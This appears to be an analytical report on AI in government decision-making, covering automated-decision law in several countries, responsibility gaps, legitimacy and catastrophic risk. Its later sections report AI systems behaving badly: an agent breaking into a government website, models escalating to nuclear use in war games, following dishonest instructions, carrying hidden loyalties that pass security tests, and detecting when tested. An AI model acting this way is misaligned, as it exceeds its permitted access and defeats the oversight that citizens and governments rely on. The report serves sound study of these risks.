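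Experts disagreed about that promise at a hearing on 23 November, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026). Joscha Rasch of Hesse's interior ministry thought the benefit of better-informed legal decisions would outweigh the risk that officials would follow the AI carelessly. Yana Gospodinova of the charity Caritas replied that a final human decision was not enough without reliable checks. Alexander Steen, a computer scientist, said explanations were not enough either, because people may trust a wrong recommendation even when the system explains it.

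The bill's critics have the better evidence, because reviewers in experiments often miss mistakes. The explanatory memorandum also goes further than the promise suggests. According to *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the memorandum envisages teaching an AI system the conditions for deciding an asylum application and which facts satisfy them. An official could still reject the system's answer, but the system would already have done much of the legal analysis. The Bundestag was still considering the bill in late November.

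Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment, and give them a way to contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Ministers wanted to make automation easier for businesses and public services, largely for economic reasons.

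The act counts a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, so a British court could face the same question about the officer who accepted 995 proposals. The answer matters less than under the EU's rule, because it usually determines which safeguards apply rather than whether the agency may use the system. A public authority still needs a legal power to make the decision. In social security, a 1998 statute lets a computer decide as long as an official is responsible for its operation.

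### Supervision rules in the EU and the United States

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits and examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.

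Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision, so having someone monitor the system and intervene when necessary could satisfy it. The GDPR and national law determine whether an agency also needs human approval. An AI agent that decides residence-permit applications, and that staff can reliably stop, might therefore comply with Article 14 but still lack the legal basis that Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

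Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as benefits and migration, to give developers and authorities more time to prepare. Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights notes in *Automatisiert ins Risiko* that systems already running by then don't need to comply until 2030. This is a poor incentive for a safety rule to create, because an authority could gain more than two years by installing its system early.

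The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a White House memorandum issued in April 2025 to speed up their use of AI while keeping public trust. It calls a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before relying on such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must also monitor the system, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer waives them.

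Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventories for 2025 and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. These figures don't show how many decisions machines make, because an inventory counts a system once whether it drafts letters or screens a million claims. Agencies also classify their own systems, and a high-impact classification means more work for them.

Unlike Sweden's short provision, the memorandum sets out in some detail how to manage a risky system. But its protection is weaker than a statute's, because a president can withdraw the memorandum without a vote in Congress. Individual statutes and the constitutional guarantee of due process may still prevent a particular automated decision.

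### One refusal in three countries

Suppose a man's residence permit is about to expire, and he asks to stay because he needs dialysis three times a week. In his home country, the nearest clinic to his town is 200 kilometres away. An AI agent reads his doctor's letter, finds a hospital in the country's capital, decides that he could move there, and refuses his request without any official seeing the case.

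In Germany this refusal would be unlawful. Under the residence law, the authority *may* extend the permit if leaving would cause "exceptional hardship", which gives it discretion. The authority could argue that it never exercised this discretion, because the agent found no hardship, and that courts can fully review that finding. But it would still need a law permitting full automation of the decision, and the migration bill wouldn't provide one.

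Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer say that an automated decision without the required legal basis is probably unlawful but not void, so it stands until someone challenges it. If the machine also exercised discretion, the decision may be void from the start. The man would be wise to appeal in either case. The position might be less clear in Bavaria, which has a looser rule, but Article 22 would still apply there.

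Finland would reach the same result more directly. One test in its immigration law is whether refusing someone would be manifestly unreasonable given his health, his ties to Finland or other compassionate grounds. Applying that test requires considering the individual case, so the agent may not do it alone. But an official could read the doctor's letter, record that the hardship ground fails, and let software check the remaining conditions and send the refusal. A person would then have judged the only question that mattered to the man, although nobody would have approved the final letter.

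In Australia the agent's refusal could be valid. The Migration Act's provision on computer programs covers visa refusals as well as approvals, and some visa criteria depend on open phrases such as "compelling reasons". If the minister had arranged for the agent to decide, the refusal would legally count as the minister's own. The man could not rely on *Pintarich*, because the statute removes the need for a mental process. The act may permit more than the immigration department would choose to do.

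He could still argue that the agent ignored his doctor's letter or reached an unreasonable conclusion, as he could if an official had refused him. In many visa cases, he could also ask a tribunal to decide the matter afresh. The act also requires the program to operate under the minister's control. Parliament wrote that condition in 2001 with ordinary software in mind, and it is harder to apply to an AI agent. If the agent had searched a hospital database without permission, a court might well doubt that the minister controlled it.

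If an official signed the agent's refusal, the German and Finnish answers would become less certain. German law places few restrictions on software that only advises, and Finland's section 53e applies only when no person reviews and approves the decision. But if the official relied heavily on the agent, the man could use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the agent had effectively made the decision, though his main problem would be proving it.

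### Does a ban lead to cruder rules?

Supporters of a ban on automated discretion can argue that the ban keeps choices visible and open to challenge. Under a ban, a legislature that wants a machine to decide late claims for housing benefit has to write down which excuses count. Voters can read the list, newspapers can criticise it, and a court can decide whether it is lawful. If an AI system is instead left to interpret "good reason", it may follow an equally harsh policy that nobody has written down.

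Critics reply that the ban encourages agencies to replace a sensible standard with a crude rule. If "good reason" becomes "14 days in hospital", the statute no longer leaves a choice to make, so full automation becomes lawful. The tenant who spent nine days in hospital would then lose her claim because of a ban meant to protect her from automated decisions.

Governments do rewrite laws in this way. Since July 2018, Danish ministries have had to make new legislation "digital-ready", which includes using simple rules and objective criteria so that agencies can process cases automatically. But Denmark adopted this policy to make administration more efficient, at a time when software couldn't apply a vague standard. Language models weaken that technical reason for writing crude rules, but a ban on machine discretion would preserve a legal reason.

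How much this matters depends on how accurately the AI would judge. Suppose 10,000 tenants apply late and 3,000 of them have a good reason. The 14-day rule accepts 1,000 of those with a good reason and refuses everyone else, so it unfairly refuses 2,000. An AI system that judged 90% of each group correctly would unfairly refuse only 300, although it would also accept 700 tenants without a good reason. It would make 1,000 mistakes, half as many as the rule, and most of them would favour the tenant.

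But 90% is an assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused 68% of Afane and colleagues' incomplete files under a standard request. At that rate, 2,040 of the 3,000 deserving tenants would lose unfairly, slightly more than under the crude rule. An agency would need to test its own system before claiming that it wrongly refused fewer deserving tenants than the rule.

German experience gives the critics only limited support. After almost a decade of section 35a, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find that authorities have barely used fully automated systems, while software that advises officials has spread widely. This suggests that authorities more often get around a ban by keeping the standard, letting a machine propose the answer and having an official sign it. How well the ban protects people then depends on how well that official checks the machine's answer.

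The Finnish customs rule offers a compromise by letting a computer approve requests but leaving refusals to officials. In the example with 90% accuracy, the system would accept 3,400 tenants at once and leave 6,600 for officials, who could catch the 300 unfair refusals. That would cut the officials' work by about a third and still give a human decision to everyone who might be refused. The rule would work less well where approving one person's request harms another. For example, if a new building would block a neighbour's light, the neighbour would get no human decision before the building permit took effect.

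## Who answers for a decision that no person made?

Under Australian law, an AI agent's refusal of a residence permit could count as the minister's decision. Suppose the man who needs dialysis goes home after such a refusal, the hospital the agent found for him has no free places, and he dies. The minister has never heard of him. The developers did not foresee the refusal, no official chose it, and blaming the software seems pointless. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is morally responsible for a death like this, and call this a responsibility gap.

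### How the blame disappears

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we may blame people only for what they could control. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, we blame the person who lit it, who knew how candles behave, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use.

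Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom a court should try. The argument that nobody is to blame has four premises:

- People are to blame for an act only if they could foresee and control it.
- The designers of a truly autonomous system cannot foresee or control its particular acts.
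- The person who deploys the system does not choose those acts either.
- Nobody can blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.

Sparrow adds that an army owes its enemies somebody who can answer for their deaths, so it would be wrong to use such weapons.

The premise that a machine can't be held responsible is the safest. Sparrow thinks punishment must make its target suffer, in a way that would trouble us if we found we had punished the wrong one. An agency can retrain or delete an AI agent, which may prevent a repeat of the mistake, but nobody has shown that this makes a current system suffer. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, leaves open whether future machines could feel pain, but points out that pain would not be enough to make them responsible, since a dog feels pain and we don't hold it responsible for knocking over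 a vase.

The premise about designers is weaker than it was in 2004. Matthias's lift learned while it carried passengers, but a language model normally stays the same between updates, so its developer can test the version that an agency will use. Afane and colleagues found that several models often decide benefit claims without the necessary facts. A developer who knows this can expect a similar system to wrongly refuse some claimants, but can't predict which ones. Sparrow accepts that negligent designers are to blame, but thinks that if they openly disclose a system's limits, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway.

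### Answering for the choice to deploy

The Cambridge chapter compares that user to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but he knew the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, an official who deploys a system she knows is unpredictable is answerable for the harm it does if she could have expected that kind of harm.

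Sparrow considers a version of this reply, in which a commander who orders long-range artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But he thinks the comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, because punishing the commander for choices he did not control would be unfair. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to blame. The Cambridge chapter uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, that the officer who gave the child a gun is responsible.

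The chapter's argument is stronger. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them as soldiers, an offence that does not depend on whom the children killed. An official who deploys a permit system likewise makes a choice that others can judge separately from each refusal. If the system handles 20,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, it will wrongly refuse about 200, although nobody can name the victims in advance. It would be unfair to treat the official as if she had decided to send the man to his death, but a court or parliament can make her defend her decision to let those 200 refusals stand without review.

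Deciding who pays is easier than deciding who is to blame. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and a government can compensate a family without proving that any official did wrong.

The Cambridge chapter goes further and argues that a responsibility gap might not matter much, because engineers can prevent a repeat by repairing the system, and a funeral can honour the victim without anyone being punished. This is less convincing when the system belongs to a government, because a minister who never risks blame has less reason to pay for the tests that would have found the fault.

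### When many people share the work

The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the harm. But as evidence accumulates, it becomes harder to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. An agency that asked an AI agent to research medical spending in early 2026 might have been surprised if the agent broke into a government website, but it could hardly claim surprise after the Medicare incident.

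Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people contribute to a disaster. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. According to the Cambridge chapter, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made the danger worse. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to work out how much each had contributed.

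But work can also be divided so that nobody seems to be at fault. Suppose a company updates its model, and the new version is stricter about medical evidence. The company tested the update on general tasks, a contractor kept its instructions unchanged, and the immigration agency tested the previous version thoroughly. Everyone has done their job, yet wrongful refusals double. Somebody should have tested the new model with the contractor's instructions. If nobody had that job, the fault lies with whoever divided the work, perhaps a government that left office years ago.

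A government can reduce this problem by naming a responsible person before the system starts. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the attorney Arthur Sidney argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. The same person needs both, because an official who signs for a system but can't switch it off is a scapegoat, which is the unfairness that worried Sparrow.

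### Why blame is not enough

If the minister resigned over the man's death, somebody would have answered for it. But the resignation would not settle whether the state had the right to decide his case that way, which is a question of legitimacy. People have reason to accept a legitimate decision even when it goes against them, because a body with proper authority made it in a proper way.

Public authorities have to meet a higher standard here than most businesses. The man cannot take his application elsewhere, as a dissatisfied customer could. He needs reasons so that he can challenge the refusal, and a court needs them to check that the authority used its power for the right purpose. In a democracy, that power should also come from a law that elected representatives passed, and those who use it should answer to people voters can remove.

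*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) separates knowing why a government made a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the US Supreme Court allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The majority reasoned that voters would then know whom to blame. But a voter who knows that the president is responsible for a million decisions still doesn't know the reason for any of them. Similarly, if a minister accepted responsibility for everything an AI system decided, the public still wouldn't know the reasons for those decisions.

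Caputo sees an old pattern here, which he calls the capability-accountability trap. New technology creates problems that only an expert government can handle, but the more expert the government becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and voters to check its work. In the nineteenth century, American courts and state legislatures struggled to work out fair railway rates. Congress created an expert commission in 1887, and courts gradually came to review its procedures rather than its conclusions. Almost a century later, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during deliberations on a pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

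The procedures then became a burden themselves. Changing one number in an American air-quality standard recently took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments.

Caputo hopes AI can break this pattern, because checking a decision generally takes less work than making it, and AI systems could check far more decisions than people can. He accepts that his proposal fails if the work of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems. It may also fail if the automated checkers miss what matters, as OpenAI's grading model did.

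### Does automation undermine an agency's authority?

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that an agency gives up the qualities that justified its power when it hands its decisions to software its own staff don't understand. Legislatures give agencies broad powers, they say, because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to circumstances.

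Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning can fit within existing American legal principles. An agency has to specify mathematically what an algorithm should predict or maximise, which is often more precise than the instructions a statute gives officials. Courts applying the constitutional guarantee of due process weigh the risk of error against the cost of extra procedure, so a more accurate system might satisfy them better than a human official would.

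Calo and Citron's criticism applies best to cases like Robodebt, in which software replaced experienced staff, and less to software that helps such staff. Coglianese and Lehr's argument works well for a model that predicts missed court dates, because the agency has defined exactly what to predict. It works less well for an AI agent that must decide whether a tenant had a "good reason", because the agent's instructions may be as vague as the statute.

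### Values inside a technical setting

Even a precise objective can hide a political choice. In the earlier example, 10,000 tenants applied late for housing benefit and 3,000 of them had a good reason. Suppose the agency can choose between two settings for its AI system.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving tenants refused | 300 | 600 |
| Undeserving tenants accepted | 700 | 200 |
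| Total mistakes | 1,000 | 800 |

An engineer whose job is to minimise mistakes will choose the strict setting. But if refusing a deserving tenant is twice as bad as paying an undeserving one, the lenient setting does less harm, with 1,300 points against 1,400 for the strict one. By choosing a setting, the engineer has also decided, probably without noticing, how many wrongful payments are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal. Testing can show how many mistakes each setting makes, but it can't answer that question.

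Caputo calls it "values laundering" when an AI system makes a contested choice look like a neutral calculation. He thinks such choices need democratic approval, which no AI system can supply, however capable. He also notes that scholars have made a similar complaint about scientific advisers, so the problem is not unique to AI. Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions, such as those about benefits, where officials have little discretion. The example suggests that even these decisions require somebody to choose between values.

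These choices become harder to trace when one system pursues several goals. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that lets a single platform manage traffic, electricity, policing and budgets. The platform gradually shifts investment to districts that are already doing well. It also sends more police to areas with more recorded crime, and those police then record even more crime there. The software is working as designed, but no official can fully explain how it balanced the city's goals. Residents complain to their elected representatives, although the system's designers set the priorities long before.

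### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. They also warn that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. A permit system might measure the distance to a hospital accurately but give little weight to the relatives who look after the man between treatments.

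The argument from dignity is that the state owes the man a hearing from someone who can understand what a refusal would mean to him, even if a machine would reach the same answer.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) rejects a general right to have a person make the decision. He considers four possible grounds for one and finds that none justifies it: greater overall accuracy, the chance for people to take part and receive reasons, individual consideration, and the prevention of wider harm to society. He would usually give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, one that also protects due process, privacy and equality. This right requires more than calibration in the statistical sense, which means that things predicted to be 10% likely, for example, happen about 10% of the time.

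Two of his examples show why the question is difficult. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes, and the people who took over the search found far fewer. But when Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance over a mistaken automated background check, the error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

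A right to human review does not always improve accuracy either. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that wealthy parents might use appeals to raise their children's grades when those grades were already correct. Suppose software grades 1,000 exams and gets 50 wrong. Teachers hear 200 appeals, correct ten wrong grades and raise 60 that were right, leaving 100 wrong grades instead of 50. The essay therefore favours reviewing the whole system's performance as well as individual cases.

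Coglianese supports Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may eventually demand AI ones. If the better decision is what matters, a person might sometimes have a claim to a decision made by AI.

Huq is closer to his opponents than this suggests, because he would not use machines for morally charged judgments or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Deciding whether illness excuses a late application, or whether sending a sick man home would be too harsh, is at least partly a moral judgment. The right he proposes therefore fits these decisions less well than it fits a forecast of who will miss court.

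People whom a well-calibrated system treats wrongly also need someone who can hear their side and change the result, even if the system is right 98% of the time. That is a good argument for access to a person after a dispute, which some countries already guarantee, but a weaker one for having a person make every initial decision. The case for a human decision-maker is stronger when the state accuses someone of wrongdoing, as Michigan did with its fraud findings, than when it calculates a pension.

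### Is a model easier to examine than an official?

Caputo calls human minds "true black boxes" because people often can't accurately report what influenced their judgment. An agency can give a model the same file a thousand times, change only the applicant's nationality, and compare the answers. It can't do this with an official, who would remember the file. If the agency finds a bias in the model, it can try to correct it for every applicant at once.

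Matthias was less optimistic about learning systems. Engineers could read and correct the explicit rules in older expert systems, but a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, stores no such rules, so they had to infer from its behaviour what it had learned. Researchers have since begun to trace how these networks reach their answers, but Caputo acknowledges that current methods reveal little about how large models work.

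For now, an agency can therefore establish what a model does much better than why it does it. From what the model does, the agency can discover that it treats two nationalities differently, but can't tell the man why the model decided against him despite his doctor's letter. If an official had made the decision, a lawyer could ask that official why under oath, although the official might be mistaken or lie.

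The agency can run its tests only if it has enough access to the model. A supplier may refuse an audit, saying it would reveal trade secrets, or may make it expensive to switch to a competitor. Caputo would let courts and outside experts examine such systems in confidence. He thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

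## Could unsupervised AI in government cause a catastrophe?

Robodebt and MiDAS seriously harmed many people, but lawyers, journalists and inquiries eventually exposed them, and governments paid some of the money back. A catastrophe would be national or global harm that nobody could put right. Delegating decisions to AI might lead to one if automated forces escalated a conflict before anyone could stop them, if a ruler used AI to replace officials who would have refused an illegal order, or if a state came to depend on systems it could no longer check or replace. None of these has happened, so the evidence consists of analogies, simulations and arguments.

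### Escalation faster than people can stop it

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official report by the US stock and futures regulators (the SEC and CFTC).

An investment firm had set a program to sell about US$4 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Its sales target was 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

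The reselling increased the trading volume, which made the first program sell faster. For example, if volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new buyer had appeared. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) concludes that fast trading algorithms made the crash worse but didn't cause it.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause had given traders time to enter and change orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash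 Crash*.

A human supervisor would probably have been too slow to time such a pause, so the remedy for excessive speed was another automatic rule. People take seconds to react, and *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites research suggesting that only machines trade with one another at timescales below about one second. Regulators later added a longer pause, which gave people time to look at what was happening. It stopped trading in a share for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

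No authority can stop the weapons of two hostile states at once, as a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. If one country's drones fired at what they classified as an attack and the other country's air defences fired back, each government would have to stop its own weapons while the enemy's might still be firing. Missile strikes also can't be undone, whereas the stock exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards. The crews of the Patriot battery and the *Vincennes* misjudged aircraft even though they had a minute or more to decide, and faster systems on both sides would leave less time to catch such a mistake.

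### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one language model govern eight imaginary countries for 14 turns (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Each country could choose among 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

All five models tested escalated at the start of the game, even when no country had attacked another beforehand, and none significantly de-escalated later. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

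These models are now obsolete, and the researchers called their study a proof of concept. They also acknowledged that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each turn, each leader predicted the other's next move, announced its own, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, to imitate a technical fault or an unauthorised action.

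In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. A leader reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule turned a lesser step by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

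GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four of them to the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six games out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But a defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in the scenarios without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

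Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The models played to win on behalf of fictional states, and at least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The models may have treated nuclear war as a move in a game because the exercise was a game.

Models used nuclear weapons much less often in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

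Part of the gap may come from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

**1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%**

That is still half of Payne's 95%, so the design of the game probably explains much of the remaining difference. A low rate when a model answers only once is therefore poor evidence that it would stay restrained through a long crisis.

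The models' advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same crises, so their results don't show whether human leaders would do better.

None of the three studies tested the effect of speed, either. The games had no real clock, and a person could have stepped in between any two turns. The flash crash involved fast systems with very little judgment, while the models in the simulations had a lot of judgment but acted in turns. Fast systems with judgment could plausibly be more dangerous than either, but nobody has shown this.

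### What the nuclear pledges cover

Critics of these warnings can reply that no government proposes to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will remain in control of decisions to use these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The count does not include the other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea.

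The pledges make the worst case less likely, because a launch would still need a human decision. But they are political statements, and other countries can't easily inspect a nuclear command system to check whether its owner keeps them. They also don't cover many of the other ways a war could start. A government could keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons and still automate its cyberattacks, drones and air defences, which could start a war before its president had decided to fight.

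AI can also influence a decision that a person formally makes. If a president has ten minutes and an AI system has chosen which radar reports to show her and which three responses to offer, she has only limited control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans involved in all actions critical to *informing* and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. This is better than a promise about the final order alone, but it doesn't specify how much the humans must check.

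### When nobody is left to refuse

A ruler who wants to do something illegal needs other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or telling a newspaper. The chance that all 50 obey quietly is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If copies of a single AI model replace the officials, the copies may all respond in the same way. If they do, and the model has the same 5% chance of refusing, the ruler has a 95% chance of success. The 8% figure is too low for real officials, because they influence and frighten one another and the ruler can dismiss those who refuse. But replacing 50 separate decisions with one still makes the ruler's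 task easier.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to him. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into military systems. Those systems would pass every security test and later act against the government. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks.

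The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, mentions an estimate of about 10% for the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. Nobody can check that number against past cases, because no such coup has happened. The scenarios also depend on far more capable AI than governments use now, including robots that could do the work of soldiers.

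This danger depends more on discretion than on speed. Robodebt's software could send false debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people, but it couldn't have run a ministry during a coup or decided what to do when a crowd blocked the road. As long as machines could only follow fixed rules, rulers needed people for everything the rules didn't cover.

Officials can also do great harm without intending any. The public administration scholars Guy Adams and Danny Balfour used the term "administrative evil" for cases in which ordinary people do their jobs competently without seeing that they are taking part in something terrible. *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (Young, Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim, 2021) applies the idea to AI. It offers six propositions about how AI might cause or prevent unnecessary harm, and traces part of the danger to a lack of information. Managers may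 not know what kind of system they are buying or be able to observe what it does once it is running. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

A government that wants to drive a religious minority out of a city could give one AI agent a list of addresses to inspect for building faults, ask a second to end the tenancies in buildings that fail, and tell a third to offer the families homes elsewhere. Each agent would have an ordinary task, and none would be given the whole plan. Human clerks could also miss the plan, but they would have more chances to notice it because they live in the city, read the names on the letters and talk to one another.

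### Could a machine refuse more reliably?

Human refusal is less reliable than stories like the one from Moscow suggest. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. The commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to the task. Only about a dozen of the almost 500 men accepted at once, though more dropped out during the killing.

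An AI system has no career or family for a ruler to threaten. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders and test it on thousands of them before anyone relied on it. If the training worked, every copy would refuse, so the ruler could not keep trying copies until one obeyed. Davidson and his co-authors themselves want AI developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse.

Current evidence is less encouraging. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people instructed either a human or a language model to do a task where cheating earned money. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out openly dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Cheating for money is very different from a coup, though, and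 developers have a stronger reason to train models against helping with a coup.

A model that refuses every order it should still protects citizens only as long as nobody can change it. Rivera and colleagues cite research showing that safety training can be fairly easy to undo. A ruler who controls the system could retrain it overnight, which he couldn't do with an army. He could also change the law before giving an order, or have his own lawyers certify that the order is legal. Judging by Katz and Zamir's experiments, a model that refused only unlawful orders would probably carry out cruel but lawful ones.

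If the developer had the last word instead, a company could obstruct an elected government that was acting lawfully, which was the Pentagon's objection in its dispute with Anthropic. AI systems could well become better than people at refusing plainly criminal orders. But this would be a safeguard only if neither the ruler nor the developer could unilaterally change what the systems refuse, and if outsiders could test for hidden loyalties, even in models that can detect when they are being tested.

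### A state that cannot take its work back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a war or a plot. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI takes over more of these functions, people lose influence, even if no AI system ever rebels.

A city planning office might start using AI agents because they process permits faster and more cheaply than officials. The experienced officials retire, and the office doesn't replace them. The agents reorganise the records in a form that suits other agents. Ten years later, the agents start to refuse far more applications, and nobody in the office knows enough to tell whether the refusals are wrong. Going back to human decisions would mean stopping all construction in the city while the office trained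 new staff.

The same process could weaken citizens' influence over the state as a whole. A government that depends on income tax from millions of workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If most of its revenue came from a few companies that own AI systems, and machines did the work of its officials and soldiers, it would have less reason to listen to anyone else. People could still vote, but they would have few other ways to put pressure on the government if it ignored the result.

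Governments already depend on technology that few people understand. In April 2020, as unemployment claims surged, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's old computers still used. Unlike a language model, a COBOL program at least consists of instructions that a specialist can read.

But a government can depend on AI without losing control, as it already does with electricity. It can change suppliers, hire people and pass laws, and AI might help officials understand systems that now baffle them. Australia cancelled the Robodebt debts after more than four years, which suggests that democracies can reverse even a scheme they have long defended.

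Kulveit and colleagues reply that every step towards dependence can look sensible to the office that takes it, and that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. A country that kept slower human officials might lose investment to one that didn't. They explain well how a state could drift into dependence. Their claim that the drift would become irreversible is less convincing, because voters, courts and rival politicians would all have to fail to reverse it for many years. Kulveit and colleagues have no case in which AI has caused this.

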